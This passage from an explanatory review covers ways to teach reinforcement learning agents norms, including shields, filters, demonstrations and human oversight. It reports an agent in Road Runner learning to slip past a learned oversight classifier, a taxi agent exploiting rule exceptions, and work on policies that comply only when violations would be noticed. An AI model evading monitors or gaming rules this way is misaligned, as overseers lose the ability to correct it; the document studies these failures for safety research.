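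Penalties also had a drawback in this maze. An agent that gave compliance strict priority over the task stayed where it started, where it could not eat a ghost.

A filter can apply distinctions that the learner cannot make. In another test, Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. With the filter, the ordinary agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both, because its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld gave it a separate feature for blue ghosts, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

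### Violations that a filter lets through

A filter can't block a violation if it lacks the relevant fact when the agent chooses an action. In the games that Neufeld and colleagues studied, Pac-Man sometimes ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The figure of 0.001 in the table comes from a single ghost eaten this way. A shop robot would have the same problem if its sensors missed an item in its basket.

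The supervisor logs each violation, which lets designers correct some of these gaps. Neufeld and colleagues used the logs to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, then added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. In a version of the game that protected only the blue ghost, this reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from 0.01 per game to none, but the agent's win rate fell from 94 to 87 per cent. The extra norm does some of what a shield does by planning ahead, but the designers learned where to apply it from earlier violations.

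When no compliant action is left, the supervisor lets Pac-Man eat a ghost, and the game awards 200 points. If the designers set no penalty for this, an agent trained with such a filter may learn to seek out these situations. None of the tests described here examined this possibility, but it is a good reason to penalise violations even when the supervisor allows them as the lesser evil.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, made such penalties more precise by counting each action's violations. Under the earlier system, the robot at the till received the same penalty for telling the staff it could not pay as for walking out. Telling the staff breaks one norm and walking out breaks two, so with violation counting the robot can learn to prefer telling the staff. It can also weigh a violation now against later ones.

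Running a theorem prover at every step slows training. In the same paper, Neufeld gives an algorithm for constructing a "normative filter", a function that replaces the prover during both training and use, and reports that it makes training dramatically faster. This removes a practical obstacle to checking every action over thousands of training games. The filter still contains any mistakes the designers made in the norms or the labels.

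### Judging actions after the event

The system in Alcaraz's thesis, π-NoCCHIO, checks whether the agent's actions violate norms but does not block them. Its normative adviser contains a model of each party with an interest in the agent's conduct, such as a taxi company and the police. These models produce arguments and counterarguments about whether a norm applies. For example, if a norm forbids stopping on the road, the company's model produces an argument that taxis are exempt, and the police model produces a counterargument that the exemption does not hold if there is a parking space nearby. If the norm applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. Avoiding violations takes priority over the task.

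Alcaraz has several reasons for judging actions afterwards. A filter has to decide before anyone knows what an action will lead to, and it may choose a lawful step that makes a worse violation inevitable. An agent that learns from consequences can learn to accept a small violation now to avoid a serious one later. The designers can also remove the adviser after training, which keeps the parties' private information out of the finished product.

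The drawback is that the agent breaks the norms while it learns them. In the main test, a simulated taxi trained for 2,000,000 steps and took at least 10 per cent of its actions at random throughout. Half of its eight actions involved driving fast. If the speed limit had always applied, random moves alone would have caused about 100,000 violations. After training, the taxi broke no norms and earned 77 points out of a possible 79.

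In another version of the test, the taxi was allowed to drive fast with a passenger in the evening, when it counted as late, so it waited until evening to collect anyone. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reports that people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. A rule checker would not stop the taxi, because each action is allowed when the taxi takes it.

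Alcaraz proposes holding the agent responsible for exceptions it brings about. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made an exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent first minimises violations, then its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises its reward. It has to estimate from experience how likely each action is to create an exception, so this remedy also takes time to learn.

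### What happens if the shield is removed?

Alshiekh and colleagues state that a post-posed shield has to stay in place after training, but they did not test how agents behave without it. That behavior depends on what the agent learned from blocked actions.

Suppose the shield sends the grocery robot to the till whenever it tries to walk out with unpaid goods, and the robot records the resulting reward as the reward for walking out. Going to the till and walking out then both have a value of 8 in its table. If the designers remove the shield and the robot breaks ties at random, it will steal on half of its trips.

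A preemptive shield leaves the entries for forbidden actions at their starting values, because the agent never tries them. In the earlier example with 400 states, the forbidden action loses the agent 50 points and the permitted one loses it 1. After training behind the shield, the permitted action has a value of about −1 in each state, while the forbidden one is still at 0. If the shield is then removed, the agent will choose the forbidden action in every state it visits. If it is still learning, it will commit the same 400 first violations that it would have committed without a shield, only later. If its policy is fixed, it will keep choosing the forbidden action each time it returns to a state.

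Penalizing blocked attempts works better. With the same 50-point penalty, one blocked attempt in a state is enough to make the agent prefer the permitted action there, even after the shield is removed. The agent learns this only in states where it made such an attempt during training. If it keeps exploring without a shield, its random moves will break norms again.

The agent's learned behavior matters even if the shield stays in place. If the robot tries to steal on half of its trips and the shield misreads its basket on one trip in 100, the robot will steal about once every 200 trips. A robot that has learned from penalties for blocked attempts will seldom try to steal, so the shield's errors will seldom lead to a theft.

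## Can an agent learn norms by watching others?

Shields and theorem provers need written norms. Many of the norms people follow are unwritten, but a robot could learn some of them by watching. In the example of the two shops, the robot could only find out whether the food was for sale by walking out with it. If it first watched the door for ten minutes, it would see customers paying in shop A and leaving without paying in shop B, so it would learn the difference without stealing anything.

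### The supermarket experiment

Scheutz and Little built a learner that works this way and tested it in their simulated supermarket. It watches other agents perform a task and records which actions they take in each state. If it has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats unseen actions as forbidden unless told otherwise.

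After watching, the agent learns the task by ordinary Q-learning, but it takes only permitted actions, even when it explores at random. Suppose some shoppers turn left at the entrance to reach the baskets and others turn right, and neither route offers any further choices. The agent then only has to learn which way is quicker. If an action was obligatory in some state and the agent later sees a shopper do something else there, it may choose either action.

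In the main test, the agent watched 1,000 demonstrations and then had to find the baskets from a random starting point. Of the 437 positions in the shop, 88 were inaccessible or already next to the baskets. The agent learned an obligatory action for 278 of the other 349, or 80 per cent. It reached the baskets in nearly every episode from the start of training, whereas an unconstrained Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable.

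Obligations tied to individual squares in one shop are useless in a shop with a different layout. A second algorithm therefore compares whole shopping trips, finds the positions they have in common, and checks which facts change between one shared position and the next. Scheutz and Little gave it two trips, one to buy chicken and one to buy lettuce. Both shoppers arrived at the same square without a basket and left with one, so the algorithm inferred that a shopper must have a basket at some point. It also inferred that a shopper must put something in the basket, pay, and be at the exit.

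Of these four, only the duty to pay is clearly a norm. Most shops let customers carry a lettuce by hand, for example. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their agent treats as obligatory may simply be the best one in that state.

### Does the agent really never break a norm?

Scheutz and Little state that their constrained agent commits no violations during or after learning. For this agent, they plot how often it completed the task but not how often it broke a norm. Their claim rests on the argument that the agent may take only actions that a norm-abiding agent has already taken in the same state, so none of those actions can be a violation.

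This holds only if the state contains everything that the norms depend on. In the basket test, the state contained only the agent's position. If one shopper pauses near the exit to let somebody pass and another walks on, both actions become permitted there. An agent that explores may then pause there repeatedly until it breaks the norm against blocking the exit, although no shopper it watched did so. Scheutz and Little avoid a similar problem with payment by keeping separate permissions for each part of the shopping trip, so watching shoppers head for the exit after paying does not permit the agent to do so before paying.

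The argument also assumes that every action has its intended effect. If the robot's wheels slip and it ends up on a square that no shopper visited, it has no permitted action. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it reaches a square that a shopper did visit, but that is the kind of trial and error the method was meant to replace. They also suggest using the more general obligations or consulting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

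Finally, everyone the agent watches must comply. The agent does not count how often it has seen an action, so a single theft in a state is enough to make theft permissible there. If each shopper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a norm in a certain state, the chance that the agent sees at least one violation among 1,000 shoppers is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

More demonstrations make this worse. Designers could require the agent to see an action several times before permitting it, but the agent would also reject rare but lawful actions.

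Agents that learn from one another could make early mistakes permanent. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an agent that derived rules from its own behaviour every 50 episodes and then had to follow them. On average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced. Robots in a shop that learned by watching each other could similarly repeat an early error until they treated it as a norm.

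The demonstrators in the supermarket were themselves Q-learning agents. The one that showed the way to the baskets had trained for 2,500 episodes with the 50-point penalty, so it had learned the norms by breaking them. Another trained for 75,000 episodes to demonstrate the full shopping task. Scheutz and Little counted violations for an agent that learned a single shopping list from scratch, and it could commit more than 50 in an early episode. They describe the demonstrations as free of violations, but they say that agents trained with penalties still break norms after training, so someone has to check the demonstrations.

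So in the experiment, the agents being watched committed the violations instead of the agent watching them. Human demonstrators would avoid most of these violations, because people already know that they have to pay.

### Inferring rewards and penalties from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain people's behavior, and the agent then learns from that function rather than copying actions directly. A reward for a general feature, such as being near an injured person, can guide the agent in states that nobody demonstrated. Vishwanath and colleagues found inverse reinforcement learning to be one of the most popular approaches in machine ethics.

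Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use it to infer the hidden cost of breaking a norm. Their method starts from the known task rewards and a model of the environment, and calculates which additional costs best explain the demonstrations. It assumes that people choose a course of action with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its total reward. In the grocery example, where walking out is worth 10 and paying is worth 8, a hidden cost $c$ for theft gives

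$$P(\text{pay}) = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + e^{10-c}}$$

If 99 per cent of customers pay, $c = 2 + \ln 99 \approx 6.6$. This is more than the 2 points needed to deter theft, so a robot that used this value to plan its trip would pay without ever having stolen.

The method detects the norm because customers give up something to comply with it. Suppose paying also earned loyalty points worth 8. The formula would then predict that nearly everyone pays even if theft had no hidden cost, so the robot would not infer a norm against stealing. It might start to steal as soon as the shop ended the scheme.

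The method infers the costs from recordings and a model, so this step causes no violations. It also handles environments where actions sometimes fail, a case Scheutz and Little leave to future work. Glazier and colleagues measured how many of the inferred constraints were spurious and how closely the resulting behaviour matched the demonstrations, but not how an agent behaves while it is learning.

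A penalty inferred from watching others, like one that designers choose, has no effect on a trial-and-error learner until the first violation. The penalty can prevent that violation only if the agent plans with it or a filter uses it to block actions.

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used both demonstrations and trial and error to teach Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 demonstration games, which produced a penalty for eating a ghost about four times the penalty for losing the game. Over 100 games, an agent trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,268.52 points per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was about 1,370.

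Demonstrations of a norm may not show how to perform the task well, so the researchers trained a second policy on the game's normal rewards. A component called an orchestrator then chose between the two policies at every step, so an observer could always see which one was in control. The orchestrator gave a weight of $\lambda$ to the rewards inferred from the demonstrations and $1-\lambda$ to the normal ones. When $\lambda$ was 0.215 or less, Pac-Man ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 he ate almost none. With moderate weights, the orchestrator used the policy trained on normal rewards until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, then switched to the policy learned from demonstrations while the ghosts were scared.

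All of these results come from test games. Noothigattu and colleagues did not report violations during training, but there were probably a great many, since the ordinary policy learned in a game that rewards eating ghosts. The demonstrations were synthetic and came from an agent that, as in the supermarket, had first learned the norm by trial and error, with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. The researchers made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error.

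Inverse reinforcement learning can also be slow. When Scheutz and Little applied a standard version to the basket task, it ran for about 50 hours. It recovered the reward for reaching the baskets and the penalty for each step, but nothing that helped the agent learn norms.

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures violations while an agent is still learning its constraints. The agent learns to recognise the actions it has to avoid and masks them (removes them from its choices). Violations were more frequent early on, when the mask was still untrained, and then fell quickly to near zero. Over the whole of training, they stayed below those of PPO and of a Lagrangian version of PPO. Training the mask on demonstrations beforehand might prevent some of the early violations.

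### Learning from people who are doing something else

It can be hard to find people to demonstrate a robot's exact task. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so an agent can also learn from recordings of people jogging or wandering about. Their method, ethics shaping, uses the recordings to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each state. The agent receives a penalty for an action that people almost never take if it is more likely to take that action than they are. It receives a bonus for an action that people nearly always take and that it would otherwise neglect. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the human one.

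In one test, a robot had to cross a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. The room held 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforted a crying baby but hurt a quiet one. The task reward did not depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes were equally short. In the other tests, a simulated car had to avoid injured cats or pick up elderly people stranded in traffic.

Wu and Lin plot violations for each episode of training, which few researchers in this field do. Agents with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and hit significantly fewer cats than agents without it, and collided with other cars about equally often. The robot comforted more babies than the simulated people it had learned from, because those people only reacted to babies next to them, while the robot took babies into account when planning its route. Wu and Lin conclude that their method greatly reduces the total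 number of unethical decisions during learning. It doesn't eliminate them, because the agent is still penalized only after it acts.

The other agents had no information about ethics, so the comparison was an easy one and does not show whether learning from human behaviour causes fewer violations than penalising each violation directly. Vishwanath and colleagues found that this weakness is common in the field, where research groups rarely share test environments and usually compare their agents with ones that ignore ethics.

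The human data were again synthetic. In the milk test, they came from random walks that spared quiet babies and comforted crying ones with a probability of 0.95. Glazier and colleagues object that the method relies on simple counts, so it is likely to find many constraints that do not exist, and that designers have to set several thresholds by hand.

A small calculation supports the first objection. With the confidence setting that Wu and Lin used, the estimated probability that people take an action is proportional to $19^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of times they took it minus the average for all actions in that state. Suppose that four people cross an empty square, two going north and two going east. The estimated probability of going south is then about 0.14 per cent, so a robot with a threshold of 1 per cent would incur a penalty for going south. But even if all four directions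 are harmless and people choose among them at random, there is a 32 per cent chance that nobody goes south.

On a square that nobody has crossed, the robot estimates a 25 per cent probability for every direction and incurs no penalty for any move. Scheutz and Little's agent would treat every action there as forbidden. Neither agent has any evidence about the square, so its designers have in effect decided in advance whether it will risk breaking a norm or get stuck.

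### Language models as a source of norms

Large language models are trained on text that includes a great deal about how people expect one another to behave. A robot could therefore use a model to learn that shoppers are expected to pay, even if it has never observed one.

A language model can prevent a first violation only if the robot consults it before acting. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use one only after the agent has learned its task. The model's moral feedback then replaces human feedback in a second round of training. The model judges possible actions from five moral standpoints, including duty, consequences and care. This may improve the finished agent, but it cannot prevent violations in the first round.

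The agent in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) infers constraints, expressed in ordinary language, from text demonstrations and its own interaction with the environment. In a small text-based navigation test, it handled changed conditions and hostile prompts better than a model trained by standard methods. An agent that learns partly from interaction may still break a constraint before inferring it.

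A language model can also write rules in advance. In *AIR* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 used a description of an agent and its tools, three sample rules and some examples of risky tasks to write rules for detecting and repairing dangerous actions. The rules worked well overall without correction, though some fitted the examples too closely and others were too abstract to apply. *AIR* recommends that people check them. The test involved agents carrying out tasks and did not measure violations during reinforcement learning, but such rules could also go into a shield.

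Language models are not a fully reliable source of norms. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers reversed a model's moral verdict by rewording a question without changing its moral content. It also warns that a model may give a verdict when it should ask for more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and note that most tests check whether a model agrees with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. A robot in a shop, by contrast, has to notice for itself which features of its situation matter.

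Correct examples can also lead models to break rules. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small language models on queues of ten decisions, such as which files to delete. One file late in the queue was under a legal hold, which made deleting it a violation, though the instructions did not state that rule. Sometimes an earlier file looked similar but was safe to delete. After correctly deleting that file, models were more likely to delete the protected one.

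### Can behaviour show which norm people are following?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot teach an agent to be moral. One of their main reasons is that the same behaviour is compatible with several different norms. A robot that sees customers pay could infer that everyone must pay, that people must pay when a cashier is present, or that customers enjoy visiting the till. Even a robot that had seen the right action in every state would not know why it was right.

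Noothigattu and colleagues checked their method on a Pac-Man agent that played for the game's normal rewards, which are 500 points for winning and 200 for eating a ghost. The method inferred rewards that made eating a ghost worth twice as much as winning. The researchers considered the two sets of rewards almost equivalent because they led to nearly the same best policy in that maze. In a different maze, where Pac-Man had to choose between eating a ghost and winning, the two sets could lead to opposite choices.

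Motives raise the same difficulty. Knoks and Slavkovik compare a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with one who donates to look good. The donations are identical, but only the first person would be likely to give in secret. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) applies this point to training language models. Demonstrations contain no information about what a model should do when nobody would notice a violation, so they fit both a policy of always keeping a secret and a policy of keeping it only when a leak would be discovered. Penalties don't distinguish the two policies either, because they follow only the violations that somebody notices. The paper concludes that something outside the training rewards and beyond the model's control has to enforce the norm.

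Demonstrators may also follow no norm at all. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who can buy a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to them, or steal it and risk a punishment worth −100. If the probability of getting caught is below 30 per cent, stealing has a higher expected value than buying, and an agent that learns from shoppers who steal for this reason will learn to steal too.

Some norms do not correspond to any reward function over the agent's states. Arnold and colleagues give an example where the right action in one state alternates between two options depending on where the agent has just been. Any reward function over those states has an optimal policy that always takes the same action there, so an agent following that policy is wrong half the time. Adding the agent's history to the state solves this, but somebody has to decide which parts of the history matter morally.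 If the state included the entire history, the agent would never visit the same state twice and could not generalise from anything it had seen.

Wu and Lin answer that their data come from people with many different goals. If joggers, shoppers and wanderers all avoid stepping on babies, they probably don't do so merely because it helps them reach their destination. This is a good reply to the worry that the agent will mistake a means for a norm, although people with different goals also share habits that aren't ethical norms, such as not walking into walls. Their reply to the objection about time is weaker. They propose updating the counts as new data arrive, so that the agent stops following a norm once people abandon it. This deals with norms that change over the years, but the objection is about norms that govern the order of events, such as paying before leaving.

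Glazier and colleagues choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This gives the agent a definite answer and reduces the number of spurious constraints, but the simplest explanation of people's behaviour may not be the correct one.

Scheutz and Little's method suggests a different reply, that an agent may not need to know which norm people are following. If it does only what compliant people did in exactly the same circumstances, it complies with every norm that could explain their behaviour. The robot that watched customers pay would pay too, whether they paid out of duty or because they liked the cashier. The reply fails when the circumstances differ, for example if the robot has only seen the till with a cashier and now finds it unattended.

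Arnold and colleagues recommend combining observation with explicit norms, which people can state in ordinary language. The agent could still learn from examples, and instructions could rule out interpretations that the examples leave open. The shopkeeper could tell the robot to leave the goods behind if nobody is at the till, or the robot could ask what to do in that case.

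## Can a person step in, or be asked, before a norm is broken?

A shopkeeper who follows the grocery robot can stop it at the door before it leaves with unpaid goods. The robot can also ask her whether it may leave. Either way, it can learn the norm without breaking it, and nobody has to write the norm down first. But somebody has to be there, and either she must notice in time that the robot is about to break the norm or the robot must recognise that it needs to ask.

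### Blocking actions by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human blocking on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers acted as overseer, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for catastrophic actions. The researchers define these as actions the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Whenever the agent chose one, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

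The researchers also used each decision to block or not to block as a labelled example to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at its usual speed. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it blocked some harmless actions but missed as few catastrophes as possible.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe:

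| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the overseer, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

At the reduced rate, a million frames of Road Runner would still contain about 100 deaths.

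The agent could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognize when one was about to happen and did not have to play well. Many norm violations are harder to stop. In the shop with the one-way gate, for example, a shopkeeper who waits at the door steps in too late.

Saunders and colleagues also tested what happens when the blocking stops, which Alshiekh and colleagues had not done for their shields. The overseer blocked catastrophes at first, and afterwards the agent only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

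In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from newer experience. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. It attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode while it was learning and 0.003 once the researchers switched learning off. When they also removed the randomness from its choices, it attempted none. Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not help. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

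### How the agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote, the character that chases it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, so the Blocker didn't intervene, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

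The agent could do this without understanding the Blocker, because it tried many things and the rewards reinforced whichever deaths the Blocker missed. A Blocker's error rate on examples from early training can be a poor guide to its later performance, because an agent that is rewarded for a violation will repeat the kind that the Blocker misses. In Pong, where the catastrophe was simple, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even when Saunders and colleagues connected it to an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

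Some of the Blocker's mistakes in Road Runner came from the overseer's wrong labels. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person has to spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

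where $t$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempt. In Pong, the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 attempts and 166 observations per attempt, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or four and a half hours.

A person has to watch for longer as the agent improves. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at this stage would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall off. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

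Even 120 examples are not many for a strict prohibition, because a Blocker that misses 2.5 per cent of attempted violations still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 120 in a test. A designer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them caught, to show with the same confidence that the Blocker misses fewer than one in 1,000.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. The agent could seek out catastrophes while the overseer is there to block them, which would lower $\rho$. The overseer could explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory, as long as the system that calls them back never misses a new kind of danger.

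Other researchers have varied what the agent learns from an intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv to train a classifier that recognises unsafe states and then hands control to a safe policy learned from demonstrations. The agent also learns from the safe policy's actions. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, reviews more recent systems, including RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, so the person's actions no longer have to be nearly optimal. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience.

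The labour problem has been harder to solve. According to *UniIntervene++*, operators of these systems generally still have to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and carry out the correction. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, but keeps a person ready to take over. That seems wise, since the second agent also has to learn from experience and may miss dangers at first.

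### Treating a question as an action

An agent that asks questions doesn't need somebody to watch every step, but it has to decide when a question is worth asking. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates the probabilities as it makes observations. In this model, the hidden part of the state includes the true ethical utility function, which measures how good each action is. Asking a person is one of the actions, and the answer is an observation.

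In the model of Abel and colleagues, the agent's goal stays the same and only its estimate of that goal changes, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. This avoids a problem that Stuart Armstrong had found in an earlier model, in which the agent maximises whatever it currently considers ethical. New information may change that agent's goal, so it can have a reason to avoid finding out more.

They illustrate the model with Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem. An agent can bake a cake for one person or kill three people, and it considers it equally likely that baking or killing is the ethical thing to do. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion, who knows the answer:

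| Policy | Value if baking is ethical | Value if killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking carries no penalty in this example and is the best policy, a result Abel and colleagues call sensible. It improves on the next-best policy by 0.5, so if the penalty for asking were larger than that, the agent would kill three people without asking. The fault lies in the example's numbers, which assign a 50% probability to killing being ethical and no penalty to killing when it is wrong.

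In their second example, "Burning Room", a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. It can ask, but loses 0.5 points for doing so. If there is a fire, the direct route has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the fire but gives the object a 5 per cent chance of burning. Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7 during a fire. They value the direct route at 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and at −11 if the owner cares more about the robot. They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire.

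At even odds, these values do not support that conclusion. Asking and then choosing the better route is worth at most

$$\frac{5.7 + 6.5}{2} - 0.5 = 5.6$$

which is slightly less than 5.7, so the robot should take the long route without asking. The figure of 5.7 seems to leave out a 10-point penalty for losing the object, however. With the penalty, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so the robot should ask after all. Whether it consults its owner depends on a fraction of a point.

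### Would such an agent run terrible experiments?

Abel and colleagues note that their agent would not ask if the downside of asking were too great. They regard this as a virtue, because the agent avoids any way of gathering information that might have a very large downside. They write that it would not, for example, perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are highly unethical.

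The claim depends on the agent's starting probabilities. Suppose that an agent gives a 1 per cent probability to an experiment being terrible, worth −100, and a 99 per cent probability to its being mildly good, worth 1. A single trial would reveal the truth, and there are 1,000 opportunities to perform the experiment. If the agent tries it first and stops if it proves terrible, the expected value is

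$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 989$$

If the agent asks first, the expected value is 990 minus the points it loses by asking. It therefore asks only if it would lose less than 1 point, which is the expected harm of the first trial. If it would lose 2 points, or if nobody is available to answer, the agent runs the experiment.

If the agent has nobody to ask, even a strong suspicion may not stop it. An agent that gives a 90 per cent probability to the experiment being terrible expects $0.1 \times 1{,}000 - 0.9 \times 100 = 10$ points from trying it once, compared with 0 from never trying. It holds back only if the probability is above about 91 per cent. A long future makes the agent more willing to experiment, because it can benefit many times from what it learns from the first victim. With only one opportunity, the agent with the 1 per cent suspicion would refrain, since the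 expected value of trying is −0.01.

The claim does hold for an agent whose designers have already given enough weight to the possible harm. If the terrible outcome is worth −1,000,000 instead of −100, a 1 per cent probability is enough to rule out the trial, and the agent would give up as many as 990 points for an answer. But such an agent has most of the relevant moral knowledge before it asks anyone, and the model only lets it act sensibly on that knowledge.

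### How many questions does an agent need to ask?

A robot can escape the dilemma of the two shops if it has somebody to ask. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent observes. The adviser may act quite badly, as long as she never takes an action that permanently reduces the reward still within reach and, in every state, takes the best action with a probability above some minimum $\epsilon$.

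The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's habits. It picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would never take that action under at least one of the remaining hypotheses. If so, it delegates the decision to the adviser. It removes a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold.

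Suppose the robot considers the two shops equally likely. In shop A, the adviser always pays. In shop B, where the food is free, she walks straight out on one trip in ten and goes to the till out of habit on the rest. Whenever the robot wants to leave without paying, it delegates to the adviser, because she would never do that in shop A. If she walks straight out, the robot must be in shop B. If she pays every time, shop B becomes less likely, and with a threshold of 1 per cent the robot rules it out after 44 delegations. The robot therefore never steals in shop A, but in shop B it has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing 44 payments in a row and permanently missing the quicker way out.

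Kosoy proves general bounds in terms of the agent's planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on the number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, and the bound on the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows as its three-quarter power. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the first bound doubles and the second increases eightfold, so the bound on the average loss per step halves. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten makes both bounds more than 30 times larger. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

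*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finitely many states and allows an infinite list of hypotheses. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they make up a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy might lead to zero reward, the agent lets the mentor act instead.

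A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event from a large class, even if its designers never thought of that event. Suppose the event is "the robot steals". The agent considers a model that matches the real world until the first theft and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before a theft can rule this model out. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the agent's collection, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. A pessimistic agent avoids trying anything new because of the same kind of doubt that makes an asymptotically optimal agent keep trying everything.

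The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the starting probability of the true model and $c$ is the starting probability of the pessimistic variant relative to it. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, which in effect raises $w$. The guarantee protects only against first occurrences, so it no longer covers theft if the mentor steals once.

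They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero, but they do not show how quickly. An agent that defers with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would defer about 14 times in a million steps, while one that defers with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ would defer about 2,000 times. Nobody can run the agent as described except with a very simple set of models, because the calculations are otherwise intractable.

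### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

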